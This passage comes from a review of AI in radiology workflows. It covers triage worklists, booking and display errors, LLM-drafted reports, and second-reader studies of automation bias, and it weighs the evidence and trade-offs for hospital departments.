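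More departments use AI to acquire images, and a third of those report more work. The College suggests faster scanning may give radiologists more scans to read.

Administrative help from people has a better record so far than AI. Of the departments that had added administrative support or changed their mix of staff, 70% said this had raised productivity, compared with 28% of those that had introduced AI.

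### What surveys add on scheduling and triage

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Mirza, Wazgar and colleagues, 2022) reports a July 2021 survey in which trainee radiologists in Saudi Arabia rated AI's likely impact on ten parts of the workflow, from 1 (none) to 5 (drastic). Scheduling, which most surveys don't cover, scored 3.93, close to image acquisition (3.97) and automated protocol selection (3.94).

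The survey asked about impact, not preference, and all ten scores fell between 3.64 and 3.97, so these ratings don't show that trainees would rather have AI book scans than read them. Trainees who rated one task highly also tended to rate the others highly, so the survey may have captured general enthusiasm about AI. Only 98 of 585 trainees replied, and 7% of those used AI routinely.

In early 2024, researchers in London surveyed 55 neuroradiologists, 41 general radiologists and 37 neurologists at 34 British centres about software that would sort brain MRI scans into normal and abnormal. Ward reports in *How do clinicians perceive use of AI to triage brain MRI?* that 71% preferred AI triage to the current system, in which departments mostly read scans in order of arrival within broad classes such as urgent and non-urgent. Half considered the risk of missed abnormalities acceptable, and 61%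 thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Most respondents (61%) had never used AI in their medical practice.

Reports of the survey differ on how many respondents would be comfortable with triage that involved no radiologist. Ward reports that 47% were "comfortable or very comfortable". Diagnostic Imaging's *New Survey Explores Radiologist and Neurologist Comfort Level with AI Triage* gives 47% as comfortable and another 11% as very comfortable, a total of 58%. Even the lower figure is far above the 13% of radiologists in Croatia and Slovenia who would let an unsupervised AI assessment determine treatment. Clinicians seem more willing to give up control over the order of a queue than over a diagnosis.

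### A queue of 20 scans

Suppose 20 scans are waiting and the only radiologist on duty takes 10 minutes to read each one. She opens the first immediately and the last after 190 minutes. If software moves the last scan to the front, that patient's wait falls from 190 minutes to zero. The other 19 patients each wait 10 minutes longer, which adds up to 190 minutes, so the total waiting time is the same. The move is still worthwhile if the patient is bleeding into the brain and the others have come for routine follow-up.

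Suppose the fifth scan also shows a haemorrhage, but the software fails to flag it. Without triage, the radiologist would have opened it at 9.40. With triage, she opens it at 9.50, or at 10.20 if the software also promotes three scans from further back. The delay is the same whether those three are emergencies or false alarms. If the software ranks the whole list and judges the fifth scan to be normal, she reads it last, at 12.10. In a real hospital the delay could be longer, because new scans keep arriving and every flagged one goes ahead of the one the software missed.

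In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated this on about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. Their software looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency. The most urgent was pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The table shows how many minutes passed before a radiologist finished the report.

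| Order of reading | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
| AI set for few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
| AI set for few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| AI set for few false alarms, with a waiting limit | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |

The average patient with a pneumothorax waited much less with AI, but the unluckiest waited almost five hours longer than with no AI. Setting the software to miss fewer cases didn't help, probably because it raised more false alarms. About 38 in every 1,000 X-rays showed a pneumothorax. The first setting missed about 7 of these and raised about 48 false alarms for pneumothorax. The second missed about 2 but raised over 190 false alarms, and a missed patient could end up waiting behind any of the patients wrongly flagged.

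The waiting limit moves any scan to the front once it has waited for a set time. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that this keeps the longest wait about as short as reading scans in order of arrival does, but the longest wait for pneumothorax was still 10% longer. The safeguard causes little delay overall, adding only three minutes to the average wait.

Better software would reduce these delays but would not remove all of them. In a simulation with a program that never made a mistake, the longest wait for pneumothorax fell to 320 minutes. But the longest wait for a mass, which may be cancer, rose from 902 to 1,301 minutes because the radiologists had ranked masses seventh out of eight. That ranking is a clinical judgement, and a department should know who made it.

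### Who notices a misplaced scan

No one signs off the order of the worklist. If triage software misses a haemorrhage, a radiologist who reaches the scan late can still recognise the bleed, phone the ward and sign an accurate report. The only trace of the software's error is then a long gap between two timestamps, which a busy morning could also explain. A department can therefore require a radiologist's signature on every report and still have no one checking the triage. The patient's own doctor might phone for the result, but may be less likely to do so if he believes the software finds the emergencies.

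To find such errors, a department can search its signed reports for urgent findings, then check which ones the software failed to flag and how long those patients waited. Faster reporting could hide a longer wait, so the department should measure the wait separately from the time spent reporting, as *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) does.

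False alarms are easier to notice, but they can weaken triage by teaching radiologists to ignore the flags. If that happens, radiologists will read flagged scans in their usual turn and the patients will gain nothing. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, the survey about brain haemorrhage software discussed in the previous section, found that only 18.5% of radiologists thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

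A triage label can also affect treatment directly if doctors outside radiology can see it. In interviews for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), one doctor liked the software because "we can discharge the patient much faster" when an X-ray is clearly normal. Another accepted that a minority of patients might have to come back if the software and the doctor both missed something. For these doctors, the label works as a preliminary report that no radiologist has approved, much like the visible AI drafts described earlier. Departments can prevent this by showing triage labels only to radiologists.

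### Booking, protocol and display errors

Staff notice some scheduling mistakes almost immediately. If rota software leaves a night shift uncovered, somebody complains. If booking software allows 20 minutes for a 40-minute MRI scan, the waiting room fills up. But if the booking software classes an urgent referral as routine, the patient receives an appointment six weeks away and has no reason to question it.

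Someone usually notices a protocol error, but sometimes only after the scan. A CT scan for clots in the lungs, for example, must be timed so that the injected dye is in the lung arteries. If the software chooses the wrong timing, a technologist may notice beforehand. If not, the radiologist sees poorly filled arteries, and the patient may need a second scan with more dye and radiation.

Display errors are harder to judge because a radiologist does review the images and sign the report. If the software aligns two scans badly, she can see that the slices don't match. If it fails to fetch an earlier scan, she may not notice. Suppose the 64-year-old smoker with the 14 mm lung nodule had a CT two years ago at another hospital, and the nodule was the same size then. That would make cancer much less likely, but if she doesn't see the old scan, she reports a probable cancer and he may have an unnecessary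 biopsy.

Software can do just as much harm by fetching the wrong earlier scan. Say a nodule measured 9 mm two years ago, 13 mm three months ago and 14 mm today. If the software shows only the more recent of the two earlier scans, the radiologist could mistake the 1 mm difference for measurement error and judge the nodule stable, although it has grown by more than half in two years. Requiring her to sign the report offers little protection, because she has correctly described the images she was shown.

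The software should therefore show one message when no earlier scan exists and a different one when the search failed. It should also list every earlier examination it found, including those whose images it does not display. Radiologists usually state in the report which earlier scan they used for comparison. A department can check the reports where they wrote "none" against its archive, though this won't find scans held only by another hospital.

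## Drafting the report

Software can draft a report in two ways. It can write the impression, which is the report's conclusion, from findings a radiologist has dictated. Or it can analyse the images and write the findings itself, often with an impression as well. Surveys tend not to distinguish between the two. When 11% of British departments told the Royal College of Radiologists that they use AI for "drafting reports", they could have meant either. A radiologist can reasonably welcome the first and refuse the second, because only the second does part of the diagnosis for her.

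### How the two kinds of draft work

Once the radiologist reading the smoker's chest CT has found the 14 mm nodule and dictated her findings, the software sends them to a large language model, which returns a line or two, such as "Suspicious nodule in the right upper lobe. Recommend referral to a chest specialist." The model never receives the images. It has learned from earlier reports which findings radiologists put in the impression and how they word them. According to TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI*, the American company Rad AI trained its model on over 500 million reports and adapts it to the habits of each radiologist.

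This kind of software can leave the nodule out of the impression, confuse left and right, or recommend the wrong follow-up. But the radiologist has just studied the scan and described it in her own words, so she can check the two-line impression from memory. The software can't find the nodule if she missed it.

Software that drafts from images starts much earlier. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. The model places the current X-rays and one earlier examination side by side in a square picture. An image encoder converts the picture into numbers that represent its visual patterns, and a text decoder turns those numbers into sentences. The decoder also receives the reason for the examination, the time since the earlier one and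 the name of the radiologist, whose style it imitates. The draft appears in the reporting software within seconds of the X-ray.

Some systems detect abnormalities in a separate step before writing the draft. One of the models tested in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) marks suspicious regions, sorts them into 61 categories and passes the results to a language model. Fahrner and Rajpurkar's (2025) system for abdominal CT looks for 63 findings and writes them into a structured template. An abnormality that isn't on the system's list will probably be missing from the draft, even if the draft reads well.

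Software that drafts a report from images searches the scan, selects what to mention and interprets those findings before the radiologist looks. If it writes "the lungs are clear", it has classified none of the small white dots in them as a tumour, and the radiologist can overrule that only by searching the lungs herself.

The two products may also merge. Andrew Del Gaizo, Rad AI's chief medical information officer, told TechTarget that he expects models to summarise whole cancer CT scans and suggest findings for the report. A department that has approved an AI tool for writing impressions should therefore check whether later updates also let it read the images.

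### Impressions for 200 cancer scans

*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI and human impressions. For each of 200 CT reports on cancer patients at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, it compared the reporting radiologist's impression with one from Rad AI's customised model and one from a general-purpose language model. Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing which was which. Four were the radiologists who had written the original reports, three were other radiologists and three were oncologists. The authors all work at Moffitt or at Rad AI, which sells the customised model, and one of them, Del Gaizo, works at both.

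| | Radiologist | Rad AI's model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Conciseness, rated by other radiologists (maximum 3) | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Correctness, rated by other radiologists (maximum 3) | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Clarity, rated by oncologists (maximum 3) | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |

The original radiologists slightly preferred their own impressions to Rad AI's, but the difference could be due to chance. The other two groups had no clear preference between them. Both groups of radiologists strongly preferred either kind of impression to those from the general-purpose model, GPT-4.1, mainly because it wrote too much. GPT-4.1 is no longer new, and the length of its impressions would have made them easy to recognise.

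The oncologists, who act on these impressions, showed no significant preference among the three. Only they rated clarity, and they gave the general-purpose model the highest score. In its headline announcing the results, Rad AI (2026) nevertheless wrote that general-purpose models "fall short in usability and clarity".

The study is weaker evidence on safety. The three independent radiologists' agreement on correctness was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phadke and colleagues attribute the low agreement to legitimate differences in judgement. Another likely reason is that nearly every impression scored close to the maximum, leaving raters little variation to agree about. In either case, the ratings can't reliably identify the worst impressions, and 200 reports are too few to reveal a serious error that occurs once in a thousand.

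Rad AI's model took about 2 seconds to write an impression and the general-purpose model about 12, but Phadke and colleagues did not measure how long radiologists would spend editing the text. An older paper, *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024), measured editing time when five chest radiologists assessed AI impressions for CT scans. They spent an average of 18.3 seconds editing each AI impression, compared with 12.2 seconds for the human baseline, according to the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026). They also changed about six words per impression in the baseline, so they seem to have been editing text that a colleague had written. The experiment suggests that the AI wrote worse first drafts than a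 specialist did, but it does not show that editing an AI draft takes longer than writing an impression from scratch.

### Drafts written from X-rays

The Northwestern study is the best evidence on image-based drafts because Huang and colleagues measured them in routine care. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the software for 11,980 X-rays. They took an average of 159.8 seconds to document each one, compared with 189.2 seconds for the same number of X-rays read before they had the software. The difference was 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, with a margin of error from about 8 to 51 seconds. *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), a news release published by Applied Radiology, claims gains of "as much as 40% in some cases", but a department planning its staffing should use the average.

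Even the average saving may be an overestimate. Radiologists chose whether to open a template containing the draft, while the comparison group was consecutive earlier X-rays. If they used drafts more often for straightforward cases, some of the saving came from the easier cases. Colleagues who did not use the software got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the result, but the choice of cases still could explain part of it.

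Radiologists edited the drafts heavily. For a typical chest X-ray, they added, deleted or replaced words equal to 31% of the draft's word count. For other X-rays, such as those of knees, the figure was 63%. Huang and colleagues still found no evidence that the drafts saved less time on these other X-rays, perhaps because correcting standard phrases is quicker than dictating them.

Radiologists rated 400 reports written with the software and 400 written without it, and found no difference in accuracy. The comparison rules out a large decline but not a rise in rare, serious errors. If 1% of reports without AI contained such an error and AI doubled that rate, the reviewers would expect to find four without AI and eight with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Radiologists corrected almost the same number of reports after signing them (17 with AI, 16 without), but those counts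 leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, trained a model on 8.8 million chest X-rays and their reports from 42 hospitals, then had it draft reports for 2,145 other X-rays. Four radiologists judged whether they would endorse each report as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of reports by radiologists and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model that is now obsolete.

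The evaluators would have changed more than a quarter of their own colleagues' reports, so the comparison with radiologists is less flattering to AI than it looks. Many rejections must reflect taste or differences of opinion. AI did slightly worse when errors were counted. In the figures collected by Huang, Zhu and Ni, evaluators judged that the AI reports missed something in 18.5% of ratings, compared with 17.8% for radiologists, and contained a false finding in 11.3%, compared with 9.7%. (The review's text gives 1,527 out of 8,580 ratings for the 11.3%, but its table gives 971, which matches the percentage.) Other measures favoured the AI. Its median score for agreement with the evaluators was 4 out of 5, while the radiologists' was 3, according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*.

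Hong and colleagues' evaluators judged finished texts, but another experiment by the same group suggests that drafts influence the radiologists who edit them. MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* reports that five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI drafts.

| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest reader | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
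| Specificity, lowest to highest reader | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

The drafts made the radiologists' performance more alike. The radiologist who had been missing the most improved, but the one with the lowest false alarm rate got worse. That radiologist raised false alarms on 6.6% of normal cases without drafts, whereas all five did so on at least 12.7% with them. Drafts might help a department whose readers are cautious but inconsistent, while a department with an excellent chest specialist might prefer that she work without them.

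A larger evaluation tested First Read, a drafting product from Aidoc. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the evaluation covered over 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, and that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT and 31% on chest X-rays when clinicians used the drafts. The benefit to patients is unclear because Yesil's summary does not give the error rate without AI. If 40 in every 1,000 CT reports contained such a discrepancy, a 45% fall would prevent 18 of them, but if only 4 did, it would prevent about 2. The summary also leaves out who judged the discrepancies, whether the scans with drafts were chosen at random, and who funded the work. The size of the evaluation is ambiguous too, since one chest CT contains several hundred images.

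These studies are among the better ones. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies of AI report-writing and judged none at low risk of bias. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. The evidence on acceptance, safety and workload was so mixed that they rated its certainty as very low and did not calculate averages.

### What the breakthrough designations mean

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants Breakthrough Device Designation to products that could substantially improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious disease. A company whose product has the designation gets faster review and closer contact with the agency, but it still needs clearance or approval before it can sell the product for ordinary care.

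Three companies obtained designations for drafting software in 2026. Cognita's chest X-ray model received the first, in March, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*. Aidoc's First Read received the second in June, but only for four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays (Aidoc, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the third in November. Aidoc and Harrison.ai state that their products are for investigational use and that the FDA has not cleared them. Radiologists are using Cognita's drafts under a research protocol intended to support an application to the FDA.

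Buyers could easily confuse these designations with a clearance. Aidoc (2026) obtained FDA clearance in January 2026 for software based on the same underlying model, but that software triages abdominal CT scans and does not write reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the rest are still in development, so the other 84% have not all failed.

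The companies' own results are much better than Northwestern's. In a pilot study, Harrison.ai's drafts cut reporting time by 49%. Mosaic, which builds Cognita's models into its reporting system, claims efficiency gains of 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays. It also ran the models on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. Expert panels confirmed additional findings for every condition tested, including many lung nodules missing from the original reports. The drafts therefore contain useful information, but this test could not measure how often radiologists would have accepted it, or how often they would have missed something because a draft left it out.

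### A time budget for one report

Whether AI drafting saves time depends mostly on how carefully the radiologist checks the draft. Suppose she takes 180 seconds to read an X-ray and write the report herself. With AI, she takes 90 seconds to check the draft, but one draft in five is so poor that she starts again, which takes another 180 seconds. Her average is 90 + (0.2 × 180) = 126 seconds, a saving of 30%. If a careful check takes 150 seconds, her average becomes 150 + (0.2 × 180) = 186 seconds, which is 6 seconds longer than working without AI.

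| Seconds to check a draft | Rewrites 1 in 10 | Rewrites 1 in 5 | Rewrites 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78 | 96 | 114 |
| 90 | 108 | 126 | 144 |
| 120 | 138 | 156 | 174 |
| 150 | 168 | 186 | 204 |

The right-hand column is close to the share of AI reports that Hong and colleagues' evaluators would not have endorsed without changes, though most of those reports would have needed only editing, not a complete rewrite. If one report in five has to be rewritten, the software saves time only when checking each report takes less than 144 seconds.

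A radiologist who checks a draft in 90 seconds instead of 150 probably spends less time looking at the image. Suppose that 110 of her original 180 seconds go on examining the X-ray and 70 on dictation. If she examines it just as thoroughly and then spends 40 seconds comparing the draft with what she saw, she needs 150 seconds. To finish in 90 with the same comparison, she has to cut the examination to 50. The software saves her at most 30 seconds of writing, and the rest of the gain comes from looking less. This may be safe if the draft is reliable enough to guide her eyes, but by signing she then vouches only that she found nothing wrong with the software's search of the image, rather than for her own search.

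Radiologists may gradually adopt the shorter check without deciding to. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI-drafted reports. Over the experiment, their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts considered acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have become more skilled at using the software, less critical of it, or both. A department that records only speed couldn't tell which.

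A hospital should therefore decide what sign-off requires before it counts on saving time. If it wants radiologists to search the images independently, they should do so before opening the draft, and managers should expect to save little more than dictation time. If it accepts a quicker check, it should tell its radiologists so, because they remain responsible for every sentence they sign. The worst arrangement is a written policy that requires a full search and a daily quota that radiologists can meet only by doing the quicker check. This problem mostly doesn't arise when AI drafts the impression from findings the radiologist has dictated, because the radiologist has already searched the scan.

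### Omission, invention and inherited wording

An omission is a relevant abnormality that the draft leaves out. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues searched the text of the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. Radiologists had reported 33 of these and alerted the treating doctors. The software failed to flag nine, and its drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. These were hard cases, as radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but the radiologists still considered them important enough to alert the treating doctors.

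Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading the draft. The phrase "no pneumothorax" reminds the radiologist to look for one, but if the draft doesn't mention the ribs, nothing in it will prompt her to check for a fracture.

Invented findings are easier to catch because the draft names something the radiologist can look for. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes an AI report from Hong and colleagues' research that correctly identified a broken left collarbone the radiologist's report did not mention. The AI report also described a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and it referred to a CT scan although the model had received only an X-ray. Rejecting the whole draft would have meant losing the fracture finding, while accepting it could have led to treatment for a collapsed lung. The radiologist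 would have had to check the patient's records to catch the imaginary CT scan, because studying the X-ray would not have exposed it.

The third kind of error is wording that sounds too routine to question, such as calling a nodule "unchanged". In AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, Babyn and Adams, two Canadian radiologists, point out that the tool used in one of these experiments considers only single chest X-rays. Such a tool has no basis for calling anything unchanged, but the word is so common in real reports that a tired radiologist could easily sign off on it. For the smoker with the lung nodule, this could lead doctors to mistake a probable cancer for an old scar.

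A report drafted by AI can read well and still be inaccurate. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (2026) had a radiology model called RadVLM write reports for 3,000 chest X-rays and measured how well its findings, and the relations between them, matched those in the reference reports. The average score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure also penalises harmless differences in what the reports mention, so this score does not mean that three-quarters of the findings were wrong. The problem may get worse when a hospital buys software developed elsewhere. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* warns that differences in patients, scanners and reporting style can cause a model to produce fluent reports with little information about the particular patient.

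Once a radiologist signs a report, a phrase kept from the AI's draft looks the same as one the radiologist wrote. The next radiologist may read "unchanged" in the earlier report and take it as evidence that a colleague compared the scans. Hospitals also train drafting software on their own signed reports, as Northwestern did, so the next version could learn to make mistakes that radiologists repeatedly fail to correct.

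## Finding abnormalities and suggesting diagnoses alongside a radiologist

Radiologists like the idea of AI as a second reader. But AI can correct a radiologist only when the two disagree, so its value depends on how well she judges which is right. In experiments, radiologists often misjudge this, rejecting correct AI output or accepting incorrect output.

### What breast radiologists chose

Most surveys let radiologists approve of a use of AI without giving anything up for it, whereas a discrete choice experiment makes them weigh one feature against another. Respondents repeatedly choose one of several hypothetical products with different features, or none, and their choices show how much each feature matters to them. *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) used this method with German radiologists because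 it suits products that few people have bought yet. Price was one of the features, so the researchers could also estimate what radiologists would pay.

The usual analysis scores each product by adding up the values of its features, then converts the scores into probabilities of being chosen. Suppose tool A scores 1.0, tool B 0.5 and working without AI 0. The chance that a radiologist picks B is e^0.5 / (e^1.0 + e^0.5 + e^0), or 31%. If B shows its marks later in the reading, and this adds 1.0 to its score, the chance rises to 55%. Researchers find the scores that best fit the choices radiologists made.

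Hendrix and colleagues (2022), in *Radiologist Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support During Screening Mammography Interpretation*, surveyed 66 of the 150 American radiologists they invited. Each chose eight times among two hypothetical cancer detection tools and reading without AI. They wanted to see the tool's marks only after their own reading, and favoured a tool that would detect 94% of cancers while marking fewer than 25% of examinations. AuntMinnie reports that they preferred tools that either left the workflow unchanged or prompted a second reading of highly suspicious examinations.

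Between 46% and 60% of respondents intended to adopt any of the tools offered. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic but would refuse a tool if they disliked its features. According to AuntMinnie, experience with computer-aided detection, an older generation of software, may have influenced these attitudes. That software did well in early reader studies, but large population studies did not reproduce the benefit.

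Choosing a hypothetical product requires no commitment, so respondents may not act on intentions of this kind. In the Society of Breast Imaging survey, about 47% had implemented detection AI and another 11.2% planned to, according to RT Medical. The total of about 58% is close to the upper figure for intentions, but the two samples differ.

In countries where two radiologists read every screening mammogram, AI could replace one of them or join both. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) found that 44.7% of Swedish breast radiologists preferred replacing one reader, 29.8% preferred adding AI to the existing pair, and 4.3% preferred AI alone.

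### One marked mammogram in 44

The tool that the American radiologists preferred would be wrong nearly every time it marked an examination. If it marked the full 25% of 10,000 screening mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, at least 2,440 of the 2,500 marked examinations would show no cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 56 | 2,444 | 2,500 |
| Not marked | 4 | 7,496 | 7,500 |
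| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

About one marked examination in 44 contains a cancer (2,500 / 56.4). A mark therefore raises the probability of cancer from 0.6% to 2.3%, which gives the radiologist reason to look again but little reason to recall the patient on that basis alone.

Even one in 44 overstates how much the tool helps as a second reader, because the radiologist will find most of those cancers herself. If she finds 50 of the 60 unaided and the software marks 8 of the 10 she misses, only about one mark in 310 shows her a cancer she would have missed. At 30 seconds each, the 2,500 marks take her 21 hours. Finding eight more cancers may well justify that time, but she has to keep examining each mark carefully, even after hundreds that show her no new cancer.

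In her daily work, however, she will find that she is right 98% of the time if she dismisses every mark without looking, and more than 99.9% of the time if she relaxes whenever there is no mark, because only about one unmarked examination in 2,000 contains a cancer. She can therefore start to ignore the marks, which loses the benefit of the software, and also to rely on their absence, which could lead her to miss some of the four cancers the software didn't mark.

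A tool that marked fewer examinations would be easier to take seriously. If it marked 10% and still detected 94% of cancers, one in 18 marked examinations would contain a cancer. The experiment's 25% figure was an upper limit, and a department can ask the vendor what percentage the tool marks at the threshold the department intends to use.

### 227 radiologists and a more accurate program

In the largest experiment on how radiologists use AI predictions, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, first issued in 2023 and since revised). For some cases the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and for others they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. They used a slider to report how likely each finding was, and the researchers compared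 their answers with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

The software, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (white areas where the lung should contain air) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. On these, CheXpert ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

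When radiologists saw the software's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the software's shrank by 18.3%. But their answers came no closer to the specialists' on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4.0%.

On average, AI did not change radiologists' performance, but it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a finding a probability near zero, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also did better with AI when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was there.

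Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. One is automation neglect, giving the software's output less weight than it deserves. They model a radiologist's final judgement as

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI evidence) + d × log(her own odds)

where correct reasoning requires b and d to equal 1. If b is smaller than d, she underweights the AI relative to her own view. If b is larger, she overweights it, which is how they define automation bias. Their estimates, from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI, were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

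Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients and the software gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. That patient's odds are nearly four times the average. A radiologist who put the chance at 20% should raise her estimate to about 49%, provided the software's evidence is independent of hers. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to about 30%.

The other mistake is to treat the software's prediction as independent evidence. The software has analysed the same X-ray as the radiologist, so its prediction partly repeats what she already knows. Suppose she has noticed a faint shadow and puts the chance of the finding at 50%, while the software, working from the same shadow, gives 30%. She should probably lower her estimate a little. But 30% is well above the 10% average, so if she treats it as new evidence for the finding, she will raise her estimate instead. Under the estimated weights,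 she ends at about 59%.

This second mistake is needed to explain why AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who only gives good advice too little weight still improves, just by less than she could. Agarwal and colleagues sorted cases by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as new evidence, then measured how her error actually changed.

| Taking the prediction as fresh evidence would move her | Share of cases | Change in error with AI, in percentage points |
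|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, no further than she should go | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| In the right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The large improvement in a quarter of cases roughly cancels the smaller losses in the rest.

The experiment has limits that matter to a department buying software now. The readings affected no patients, the algorithm dates from 2019, and radiologists saw only probabilities, with no marks on the image. The reference standard was expert opinion, because no definitive test exists for most of these findings. But the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally reported the cases, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

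### Who gains from a second reader

Departments that want to give AI to the radiologists who would gain most may find it hard to identify them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the radiologists in this experiment across 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was large enough to change some radiologists' rank among their colleagues. Years in practice, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

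Poor performance without AI also did not predict which radiologists would benefit from it. Radiologists who do badly on one set of cases will probably do better on the next, with or without AI, so a researcher who uses the same readings to identify weak radiologists and to measure their improvement will find a benefit that is partly luck. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same readings for both, they found a strong relationship between poor performance and improvement. It disappeared when they measured performance on one set of cases and improvement on another.

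Martin (2026) qualifies this result in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, which looks at all 227 radiologists' accuracy and at the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Someone who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar gaps. The benefit of a smaller gap makes sense, since a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong has a better idea of when to accept a correction.

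This relationship is too weak, though, to justify using the confidence gap to choose which radiologists get the software. A typical difference between radiologists in the gap (one standard deviation) was associated with only about half a percentage point of extra improvement. The relationship was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one that used a different measure of calibration.

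Martin also found that average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a difference that would remove about one error in 19. This need not conflict with Agarwal and colleagues, who report no improvement, because Martin counted yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, while they measured errors in probability on two.

Research on other tasks appears to disagree about whether juniors benefit more. *The virtual reference radiologist* tested in May and June 2023 whether AI helps radiologists work out a diagnosis. Their top three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 181 of 240 readings without AI and 188 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The least experienced radiologists improved most. All the radiologists read the cases first without AI and then with it, six days later on average, so remembering the cases may account for some of the improvement.

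*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pools earlier studies, found that junior doctors using AI performed worse than senior doctors using AI after accounting for the type of scan. Juniors could still improve more than seniors with AI, because they perform worse without it. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on chest X-rays, where radiologists who did better without AI mostly did better with it too.

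### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is easiest to see when researchers deliberately show radiologists incorrect AI output. Dratsch and colleagues reported in *Radiology* in 2023 that incorrect AI suggestions on mammograms misled even experienced readers. So experience does not reliably protect radiologists from automation bias, just as it does not reliably predict who will benefit from AI.

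In the chest X-ray experiment, the software made the errors itself. Yu and colleagues grouped its predictions by how far they were from the specialists' opinion and measured how much radiologists' error changed.

| Error in the AI's prediction, in points | Change in radiologists' accuracy with AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
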